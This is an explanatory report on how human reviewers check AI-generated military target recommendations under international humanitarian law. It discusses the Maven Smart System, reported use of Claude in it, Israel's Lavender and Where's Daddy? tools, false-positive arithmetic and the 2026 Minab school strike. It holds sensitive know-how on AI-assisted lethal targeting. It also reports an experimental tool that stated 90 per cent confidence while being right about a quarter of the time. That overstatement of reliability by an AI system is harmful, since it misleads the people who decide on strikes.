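# Reviewing AI-Generated Target Recommendations for Incidental Harm under International Humanitarian Law

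## How AI target recommendations reach a human reviewer

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits what the parties to a war may attack and how much harm to civilians they may cause in doing so. Its duties fall on the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack. Increasingly, these people receive the evidence through software. An AI decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, or estimates the effects of a strike, while a person makes the decision. A target recommendation is the system's proposal to strike a given person or object, together with any supporting data shown on the screen.

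A reviewer is anyone who checks an AI target recommendation before the strike, whether an analyst, targeting officer, legal adviser or commander. Every reviewer faces the questions of whether the proposed target is a military objective and what else the strike will harm. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Answering one question correctly does not help answer the other, since a correctly identified missile store can still share a wall with a clinic.

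### What the software does

Decision support systems were in use before they included AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. An older system might use an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly, an example from *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024). The same inputs always give the same answer, and an officer can check it by hand. Machine-learning systems work from statistical patterns in large bodies of data, and it is often hard to trace how an input led to an output.

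Nadibaidze and colleagues sort the newer systems into three overlapping types. Descriptive systems collect and present data, for example by finding a truck in drone footage and marking it on a map. Predictive systems estimate something that nobody has observed directly. Skynet, a program of the US National Security Agency, reportedly used phone records to analyze the travel and contacts of people in Pakistan and give each person a score, with high scores for suspected couriers of terrorist groups. Press reports describe Lavender, an Israeli system that rates people in Gaza, in similar terms. Prescriptive systems recommend an action, such as which weapon to use. Many products do all three, but the type of output matters to a reviewer because an analyst can check a truck's label against the footage but can't check a person's score that way.

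A targeting system performs several fairly ordinary tasks. Image models pick out vehicles, weapons and aircraft in sensor feeds. Other models search intercepted calls, radio traffic, emails and social media. Matching software compares what the sensors found with existing records, and other algorithms rank targets or the weapons available for each target. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, draft briefings and reports. Wood and colleagues object to arguing about all of these under one name, because a criticism of one system often does not apply to another. For example, an image model mistaking a bus for a missile launcher is a different problem from a language model leaving a school out of a summary.

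With decision support, a person selects, authorises or vetoes targets, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. But as Nadibaidze and colleagues point out, having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, go further and dispute the assumption that such tools merely assist. Taking Israel's reported use of AI since October 2023 as their case study, they argue that software which helps to identify, select and nominate targets can constrain human involvement in legally significant decisions, or even exclude it. Their evidence is mostly second-hand, as they acknowledge by calling the use "reported", but the concern does not depend on the Israeli case. If a system chooses which forty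 buildings an analyst will look at today, it has made part of the decision before she begins.

### The Maven Smart System

The system with the fullest public record is the Maven Smart System, or Maven. The US government owns it and the data company Palantir develops it (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to run computer vision over drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. By 2019 there were more than 4 million hours of footage. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

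Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Maven's three core functions as generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage afterwards. (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.) Maven generates targets by cross-referencing open sources with classified ones, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases.

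The user works on a map. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, described it in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) as "Google Earth for war", with white dots that show coordinates, elevation, what is at the spot and whether it is friend or foe. In live video, a yellow box appears around anything a computer-vision model has labelled a potential target, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The user can select the target, compare nearby aircraft or other strike assets, order the strike and watch the result in one interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems.

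In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare strike options by constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel, all of which concern the attacker. CSIS says Maven's interface also includes information on civilian populations, but does not explain how it appears there or how a user would notice that some of it was missing.

Analysts remain responsible for checking the labels, but it is harder to say how far they can rely on them. Manson recounts that in one early case Microsoft, which supplied models to the project, found the finer categories too difficult and settled for two, people and vehicles. A "person" label does not distinguish a fighter from a child. She adds that the models have since improved. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which helped to run the programme, has claimed that its models match or beat human analysts at detection and classification,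 but the agency was judging its own product. The best-known measure of Maven's value comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used roughly 20 people to match the output of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than two thousand. The comparison, as CSIS quotes it, includes staff numbers but no error rate.

### The language model inside Maven

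Much of the public argument about Maven has concerned Claude, Anthropic's LLM. Officials and the companies involved have confirmed part of the story. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, the layer through which Maven uses LLMs. Anthropic and the Pentagon later fell out because the company would not drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September 2026 that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that Maven's users had since tried newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok. A spokesperson then told the trade outlet MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether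 (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

Press reports differ on what Claude did within Maven during the strikes on Iran. A week into the war, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not explained how it was using the model. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude embedded, had suggested hundreds of targets, given precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* cites unnamed sources who told the BBC that imagery and other data went to Claude and other LLMs, which helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, reports that Claude does not itself recommend targets but coordinates Maven's other modules, many of which are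 older than any LLM.

The Post's version and Joshi's could both be true, since a system can suggest targets without using its language model to do so. The BBC's sources put the model closer to the choice of target than Joshi does. They also said that the department was still using Claude in operations against Iran days before the department's October statement, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's "months ago" (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Practice may have varied between the services. In March, a Marine Corps colonel said on the record that the Corps would not use Claude within Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

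The one-page reports may be the most important detail for a reviewer, because a commander late in the process may read only that page and not the underlying material.

### One recommendation through the targeting cycle

US forces follow a six-phase targeting cycle, set out in the manual Joint Publication 3-60: the commander's objectives and guidance; target development and prioritisation; capabilities analysis; the commander's decision and force assignment; mission planning and force execution; and assessment. The phases overlap, and staffs work on many targets at a time. To see who looks at what, suppose that six years before a war an analyst recorded a warehouse on the edge of a port town in a military database as a store for missile parts.

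The commander starts the targeting cycle by stating what the campaign has to achieve, such as ending missile attacks on shipping. The commander's guidance also covers the rules of engagement and who must approve the riskier strikes, and legal advisers review it. This guidance makes the warehouse more likely to become a target even before anyone has identified it, because staff will now look for anything connected with missiles.

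Most of the checking happens during target development. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of all targeting work. The analyst sees the old database entry with its coordinates and stated function, recent satellite images, and perhaps a box around two trucks at the loading door, which the software has matched with the entry. From this she builds a target folder. Other intelligence staff then check whether the evidence in the folder is accurate, which US doctrine calls vetting. In a separate step, called validation, targeting officers take legal advice and consider whether a strike would serve the commander's guidance and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. They work largely from the folder. If it still describes the building as a missile store because nobody has checked in six years, and the building is now a furniture shop,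 even a careful lawyer will base their advice on the wrong facts.

Staff also compare the warehouse with the no-strike list, a database of objects that forces may not attack unless the object's status changes and the responsible authority approves the change. In Joshi's description of the process, the same intelligence directorate builds both the target database and the no-strike list, so the list is not an independent safeguard. If the directorate misses a building's change of use, the building stays in the target database and is never added to the no-strike list. Press accounts of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 point to a missed change of this kind. If the warehouse passes these checks, staff nominate it for a strike and a targeting board ranks it against other nominations.

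During capabilities analysis, a weaponeer chooses a munition and an aim point. Software may propose weapons at this stage. Another specialist makes the collateral damage estimate, which uses a set method to forecast incidental harm. Incidental harm is death, injury or damage to civilians or civilian objects from an attack aimed at something else. Both specialists see the warehouse from above, with the weapon's expected reach drawn around it and each neighbouring building labelled with the function listed in the records.

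The commander usually receives a shortened version of the target folder. It may contain a picture, a line on the building's function, the estimate and the lawyer's opinion on the consequences. Pentagon policy still requires that humans select every target, according to Defense One, and the commander's decision is formally the decisive one. If the commander approves, the operations staff assign a unit and write the strike into a tasking order.

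During mission planning, the target passes to people who have not seen it before. An aircrew with a camera may notice a queue outside the loading door, but a ship's crew launching a cruise missile from hundreds of kilometres away may have little more than coordinates. IHL obliges those in control of an attack to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the incidental harm would be excessive, but their ability to recognise either depends on what they can see. After the strike, analysts compare before-and-after images and may recommend another strike.

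By then, a dozen people may have reviewed the warehouse, but perhaps only three of them (the analyst, a colleague at vetting and someone in the aircrew) looked at anything other than what an earlier reviewer had passed on.

### Prepared and emerging targets

The warehouse is a prepared target that staff can assemble a folder on months or years in advance. Other targets, such as a mobile launcher that leaves its shelter to fire, appear only during operations. US doctrine uses "deliberate" targeting for prepared targets and "dynamic" targeting for emerging ones. Dynamic targeting compresses the middle phases of the cycle into a quick sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Manson describes a case in Ukraine where American analysts passed on the location of what they took to be a Russian missile launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later.

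Information about an emerging target tends to be recent but limited, and the reviewer has only minutes to assess it. A prepared target was once checked with plenty of time, but everyone may still be relying on those checks long afterwards. Software can combine old information with a short review. If a system moves a years-old entry to the top of a list in the morning and the strike follows at noon, the reviewer has as little time as for a moving launcher.

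Official figures for the war in Iran give the pace of strikes but not how targets were reviewed. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, and more than 2,000 in the first 96, according to officials cited by Terrill. Stanley gives a total of 13,000 in 38 days. Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes, but that average is not the time spent on each target, because many people work in parallel and much of the list may have existed beforehand, as the heavy first day suggests. The totals do not separate prepared targets from emerging ones, so they cannot be used to work out how long a reviewer had or how old the evidence was.

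### Which rules apply, and to whom

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, contains the clearest text of the rules. Article 52 defines military objectives; any object that does not meet the definition is a civilian object, and attackers may not target it. Article 57 adds the duty of verification, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to confirm that a target is a military objective. Incidental harm falls mainly under proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to cause harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 57 also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, so an attack that passes the proportionality test can still be unlawful if a smaller weapon or a later strike would plainly have spared people without any real disadvantage to the attacker.

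More than 170 states have joined the treaty. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The treaty itself therefore binds none of the three in the war that began in February 2026, but customary international law does. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law, and it binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty on the same subject. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary IHL found that distinction between civilian objects and military objectives, proportionality and precautions in attack are all customary rules. The United States and Israel accept these core rules as binding, though they dispute some details. For instance, the United States counts certain objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as military objectives, such as oil facilities whose exports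 pay for it, and many other states do not. An American reviewer who checks a target in Iran therefore applies the rules as custom, and in daily work mostly through US manuals and rules of engagement.

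## Verifying that a recommended target is a military objective

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I obliges the people who plan an attack or decide on it to take every feasible step to verify that the target meets the definition of a military objective and is neither civilian nor specially protected, as hospitals and dams are. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances. Under this wording, a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a recommendation has not yet verified it, because she still needs a positive reason to believe that the target is what the recommendation claims.

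Article 52(3) adds a presumption about objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using one for military action must presume that it is not. Article 50 contains a similar presumption for people, and the treaty does not say how much doubt triggers either one. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges interpreted the presumption about objects in the case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. In their reading, which the Case Matrix Network reproduces, an attacker may not strike such an object without a reasonable belief that it contributes to military action. The United States long disputed that the presumption was customary law, but in July 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless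 the available information indicates otherwise.

In practice, the presumption means that those who want to strike must produce the evidence. If software flags a house because of the phones carried into it, they must show that the enemy uses the house.

### Why a wrong target is not incidental harm

Suppose a warehouse is still recorded as a missile store, though it is now a furniture shop. The specialist who prepares the collateral damage estimate relies on the record, so she forecasts two civilian deaths in the flats next door and none in the warehouse. The commander weighs two deaths against the destruction of a missile store and approves the strike. It kills sixteen civilians, including fourteen customers and staff in the shop, and brings no military advantage.

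The specialist made no mistake in her own work, but her method took the target's status as given, so the error in that status made both sides of the comparison wrong. A more accurate weapon, chosen to spare the neighbours, would only have made a direct hit on the shop more likely. A low estimate can also be harmful in itself if it makes the strike look routine and the strike therefore goes to a more junior commander for approval.

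The law also treats the two kinds of harm differently. The proportionality test makes sense only if the target is lawful, so an investigator looking into the furniture shop would ask whether the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target and whether their belief about it was reasonable. An honest mistake after proper checks is not automatically a violation. A careful harm estimate does not excuse attackers who failed to check what the building was.

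### Where the errors enter

Whether a recommendation is right depends on a series of earlier choices, many of which the reviewer never sees. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides these choices into stages to show where a civilian can end up on a target list and what could have prevented it. The stages are meant as a tool for analysis, though most have a counterpart in the US targeting cycle.

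The first step is legal qualification, which means deciding which people or things the force may attack. The decision may cover a single bridge or a whole class, such as every active member of an armed group. If the definition is too broad and includes, say, the group's tax clerks, every later step can work perfectly and still identify civilians as targets. The check at this step is a legal review of the definition before anyone builds a search around it. Wolf finds little sign that states intend to use AI for this step.

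Next, staff choose a method for sorting people or objects into targets and non-targets. Soldiers can do this when they meet someone, analysts can do it from files, or software can propose a classification for a person to confirm. Every method produces some false positives, which are civilians or civilian objects wrongly classed as targets. Staff can catch a bad choice of method by testing the alternatives on the same cases. If slow manual sorting produces fewer false positives, the faster tool puts more civilians at risk, and the commander has to justify that risk by what the speed gains. Wolf adds that software does not inherently do worse than people, so the comparison could favour the tool.

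Staff must also choose the features by which the method recognises a target. Sometimes the feature is itself the legal reason for targeting. For example, a person carrying munitions for an armed group is a target because of that act, which a camera might show. More often the feature is a proxy for the legal reason. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, whatever they wear, but in a war between regular armies a uniform shows membership reliably enough. Where fighters wear no uniform, a system has to combine many weak signs. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows all ten signs on a list has a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter. With nine signs, the chance may fall to 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which one is missing.

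Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides, in effect, how many civilians the list will contain. Wolf imagines a system in which 99 per cent of the people who show every sign are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every sign. Requiring every sign would miss the other half. Requiring only 90 per cent of the signs would find more fighters but also list more civilians. The check is to establish the false-positive rate before anyone uses the features in operations. A commander who knows that rate can also judge how much an improvement would help, because halving the errors saves far more people when 20 per cent of flags are wrong than when 1 per cent are.

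At the classification stage, the software applies the features to a particular person or building, and a reviewer accepts or rejects the result. The software may malfunction and flag someone who does not meet its criteria, or work as designed and flag a civilian who does. The reviewer can look at the data behind the flag and judge whether the flag seems right, which Wolf calls a plausibility test. He doubts that she could retrace the whole calculation in the time military operations usually allow. Or she can consider a fact the software has not used, such as a fresh photograph of the warehouse's loading door. Wolf defines the reviewer's detection rate as the share of false positives she finds.

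The last step is to identify and locate the target. A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform classifies and locates him at a glance, but a system that picks a name out of phone records still has to find the person. It may search for his face or for a proxy such as his phone. If the match is wrong, the strike hits someone who was never classified as a target. The reviewer therefore confirms by a separate means, close to the time of the strike, that the person or building at the location is the one in the file.

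### Lavender and Where's Daddy?

Two tools that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza show how these errors could combine. The most detailed account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of it. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, supports parts of it from the Post's own interviews. Wolf uses the reports as an illustration and does not claim that they are accurate.

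Lavender reportedly gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch (2024) explains the method using a 2023 presentation by a senior officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. It believes the officer was describing either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. Engineers feed in data on people whom the military already suspects, and the tool searches for others who resemble them. Everybody else in the data is unlabelled, a mixture of civilians and undiscovered members, so the tool is trained without confirmed examples of civilians.

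According to the Post's sources, a person's score could rise because he shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appeared in Hamas files, or often changed his address and phone number. Frequent changes of address and phone number are poor evidence that someone is a militant in a war that has driven most of the population from their homes.

A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If he is right, the team made an error of legal qualification, and the tool learned to flag people who communicate like civil defence workers. It would keep flagging them even if the written definition of a target were correct.

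The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that 90 per cent had a connection with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the lists. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, so a 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked. But the sample can't support a precise figure, because it reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil administration, and affiliation is a looser test than membership of the military wing. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., also said that when targets ran short "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence staff. An error rate measured at one threshold can't be assumed to hold at a lower one. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI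 in Gaza*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, warns that a low enough threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

B. said that his check of each suspected junior militant took about 20 seconds and confirmed only that the target was male, usually from the voice. In Wolf's terms, this is a feature that the reviewer adds herself. It catches one kind of error, since the army assumed that there were no women in the groups' military wings, but it cannot detect that a man is a civilian. The officers said that the people marked by mistake included police officers, militants' relatives, men who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using an operative's former phone. Most of them would presumably pass the check. A wrongly marked man also would not count towards the number of civilian deaths that commanders permitted in the strike, because the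 estimate treated him as the target.

The Post reported more variation. Its sources said that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or Habsora (a companion system for buildings, also known as the Gospel) took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. When the war began, the military cut this to one, and in some cases soldiers in the Gaza division attacked without any corroboration. Another source said that at times it was enough that the target was male. Practice may well have differed between units and weeks, so the 20-second figure should not be applied to every decision.

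The Where's Daddy? system reportedly tracked people marked as targets and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm how it works. It says the tool relies on mobile phone tracking, and argues that a phone is an unreliable stand-in for its owner, especially in a war. It also argues that neither cell-tower data nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough on its own for a precision attack. Relying on phones can cause errors of identity as well as location. If a militant gives his old phone to his brother, Lavender may score the brother on the militant's contacts. If the militant leaves his phone at home, the tracking may place him in a house he has left. According to +972 Magazine, the army on several occasions struck a home when the intended target was not inside.

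The Post reports that soldiers also used facial recognition to find people. They compared real-time photos of people in their homes with images of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches appeared accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that the men were still active members. A correct match establishes who a person is, but not whether he is still a lawful target.

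The IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. Under the IDF's procedures, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a commander from outside the intelligence staff decides on the strike. Inclusion in the database can never be the sole basis for a target. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one.

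Much of this reply concerns what the rules require, while the officers described what people did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts can be accurate if units ignored or relaxed the procedures. The denial that any system makes predictions is harder to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, where +972 Magazine quotes the officer as saying "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Both sides accept that the tool exists and that analysts use it to find suspected members. The male-only check, the 20 seconds and the 90 per cent remain allegations by insiders, although the Post's separate interviews make the first more credible.

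### The wrong building in Belgrade

Attackers can misidentify a target without using AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. American officials said they had meant to hit the nearby headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. Wolf notes that the attackers mistook the embassy for a different building rather than misjudging its status.

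The embassy might have been saved if somebody had compared the coordinates with an up-to-date record of what stood there. Better evidence about the procurement agency, or another lawyer's review of its file, would not have helped. In the Minab strike, by contrast, press accounts point to outdated data about the building itself, which would be an error of classification under Wolf's scheme. A reviewer therefore has to establish both that the target described is a military objective and that it is what stands at the given coordinates, and good evidence on one point can make it easy to overlook the other.

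### Whether the duty covers the software

Wolf argues that verification must extend to every stage at which a precaution could lower the chance of attacking a civilian by mistake, including the choice of features and the threshold, though lawyers usually discuss it as something a commander does to a target. He reasons from the rule's purpose, using the example of a force that gathers excellent evidence that a factory is a military objective, then orders the attack from so high up that the pilots cannot tell it from similar civilian factories nearby. If the duty ended once lawyers had classified the factory as a military objective, the force could lawfully undo that work by identifying the target carelessly. Wolf also cites the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing for the Yugoslavia tribunal. The committee wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating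 intelligence and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly.

Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in Munich, applies the argument to Minab in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). A commander who attacks from a distance relies on intelligence reports but remains responsible for assessing how reliable they are. Gbele extends this responsibility to software that filters or generates the reports. In her view, having a person make the decision does not satisfy the duty if an opaque or poorly validated system has shaped what that person knows. She suggests a second legal basis in Article 57(2)(a)(ii), which requires feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack.

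The treaty's wording gives some support to the opposite view, because Article 57 covers people who plan or decide upon an attack, and an engineer who sets a threshold in peacetime does neither. But the argument doesn't depend on whether Article 57 covers the engineer. A commander who acts on an informant's tip has to consider how often the informant has been right, even though she did not recruit him. She should probably know at least as much about the reliability of a tool that recommends a hundred targets a day.

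The main reply is that ordinary checks later in the process are enough. Wolf attributes this view to Israel among others, and the IDF's account of its procedures in effect defends it. On this view, the software only suggests where an analyst should look. She then examines the underlying sources, other officers review her work, and the target goes through the same legal and operational steps as any other. If all this happens, the tool's mistakes waste her time but kill no one, and there is little reason for a law about attacks to address why she opened a particular file.

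This is a good argument where the later checks are independent, and Wolf accepts that human review can correct a tool's errors. But a later reviewer may not know whether a finding came from the tool. Former senior officials told the Post that an individual analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," one of them said. A commander reading such a report can't apply extra doubt to the machine's suggestions. Even where reviewers do know the source, the argument depends on how many wrong suggestions they remove, and that number may have to be higher than people expect.

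### How false positives survive review

Suppose the enemy makes military use of 200 of the 10,000 buildings in a city. A tool flags 90 per cent of those 200 buildings and 5 per cent of the rest. A skilled reviewer then examines every flag and rejects 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the correct ones.

| | In the city | Flagged by the tool | Approved by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
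| In military use | 200 | 180 | 171 |
| In civilian use | 9,800 | 490 | 98 |
| Civilian share of the total | 98% | 73% | 36% |

The tool seldom flags any given civilian building, but civilian buildings outnumber military ones 49 to 1, so it produces 490 wrong flags and 180 correct ones. The reviewer removes 392 of the wrong flags. Of the 269 buildings she approves, 98 (36 per cent) are civilian.

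To bring the share down to 10 per cent by review alone, she would have to reject about 96 per cent of the wrong flags. The engineers could achieve nearly the same result by cutting the tool's error rate on civilian buildings from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, with no change in the reviewer's work. This is a practical reason for Wolf's view that precautions should extend to the software.

Where the tool searches matters just as much. Suppose other intelligence narrows the search to a district of 400 buildings, half of them in military use. The same tool now produces 10 wrong flags, the same reviewer approves 2 of them, and about 1 per cent of her approvals are wrong. The same tool can therefore be safe enough over a military district but dangerous over a whole city.

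The developer of this tool could truthfully advertise a 5 per cent error rate, because the tool wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian buildings, even though 73 per cent of its flags are wrong. The 10 per cent error rate reported for Lavender is comparable to the 73 per cent figure, because it is a share of the people the system marked. To avoid being misled, a reviewer needs to ask what an error rate is a percentage of.

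The published figures for the Maven Smart System are not enough to answer that question. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. These figures are already out of date if the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is right that its models match or beat analysts. In any case, a single accuracy figure does not separate the targets that the system misses from the civilian objects that it wrongly flags, and the calculation needs both. The figure also measures only how well the system recognises objects in imagery, and a system can recognise a building correctly but still attach an obsolete database entry to it.

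Confidence scores need the same caution. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental targeting tool that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. He blamed the training data. A confidence score is the software's estimate of its own reliability, so until someone has compared such scores with verified results from similar conditions, a reviewer who sees "90 per cent" beside a building has no reason to assume that nine out of ten such buildings are military objectives.

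## The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of the base. By most accounts, the US staff who prepared the strike relied on a record that still listed the building as military.

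The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, though there is strong evidence that its forces fired the missiles. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 11 March that a preliminary US military inquiry had reached this conclusion. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that Drop Site News obtained pictures of the missile fragments. An independent weapons inspector told Drop Site that the fragments all appeared to come from Tomahawks, which Iran is not known to have.

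What happened inside the US military is much less certain. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. Lawfare describes that investigation as an Army Regulation 15-6 inquiry, in which a commander orders officers to establish the facts and recommend action. The anonymous officials said it had been nearly complete for months. Al-Ahed News' *Pentagon Report on Deadly Minab School Strike Delayed* relays a Bloomberg story that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. (Al-Ahed has ties to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group.) The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report by late November 2026, so most of what the public knows about the review comes from people whose names and roles have not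 been disclosed.

### Deaths and missiles

Nobody has published a final count of the dead. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people died, and the International Commission of Jurists (2026) and Lawfare use the same figure. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* gives 168, as do Iranian state media. According to Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime*, UN human rights experts first said that at least 165 schoolgirls had died, and later UN statements gave a total of 168 dead.

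The prosecutor in Minab later gave a lower but more detailed count of 156 deaths, which Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* reproduces. The dead included 26 teachers and 120 pupils aged 7 to 12. Of the pupils, 73 were boys, so the early description of the victims as schoolgirls was wrong. A UN fact-finding mission seems to have reached the same total. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in two US strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. The counts of children differ by only a few, so most of the disagreement is about adults.

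Accounts of the number of missiles also vary. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said two. Joseph Orenstein's March legal analysis for Just Security, *When Intelligence Fails*, says that three hit the compound in rapid succession, and the Tehran Times says that at least three hit the school's buildings and grounds. An Associated Press investigation cited by Gulf News found that at least one US missile hit the school. Some of these sources may be counting different things, because Amnesty found that guided weapons also hit 12 structures in the IRGC compound next door.

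The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. It ruled out a stray missile and damage from the attack on the compound. If the mission is right, the school was a false positive and the deaths were not incidental harm in the legal sense, so a collateral damage estimate would not have revealed the danger.

### What satellite images showed

Commercial satellite images document the site's history, so the evidence for it does not depend on anonymous officials. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that an inner wall separating the school from the rest of the compound was built between February and September 2016. The school also gained its own entrance, without a security post. A 2018 image described by the Los Angeles Times shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch, with assembly rows and play markings on the ground. Drop Site reported that the school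 had operated openly for more than a decade, which would mean it opened before the wall was built.

Painted walls, play markings and an unguarded gate are hard to explain on a naval base. Together they should have raised at least a doubt, which under the law must be resolved in favour of the school. The inner wall or a football pitch alone might not have alerted an analyst, since military bases can have both. Comparing one recent image with the old description would have exposed the error.

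Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Congress in May that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base. This is hard to reconcile with the wall and the separate entrance. Even a school inside a base remains a civilian object unless it contributes to military action, and the UN mission found no evidence that this one did. Amnesty adds that Iran must keep civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible. The criticism is fair, since Iran let children go to school next to a naval base, but a defender's failure to meet its obligations does not release an attacker from its duties under IHL.

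### How an old record became a target

CENTCOM officers created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch. The agency had identified the site as military years earlier. Several people could have corrected this, but no correction reached the people who chose the targets.

Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies the targeting staff. It is unclear whether the note identified the building as a school or only mentioned new construction. Either would have been enough to prompt a second look if the database had shown that the note existed or if someone had been responsible for transferring it.

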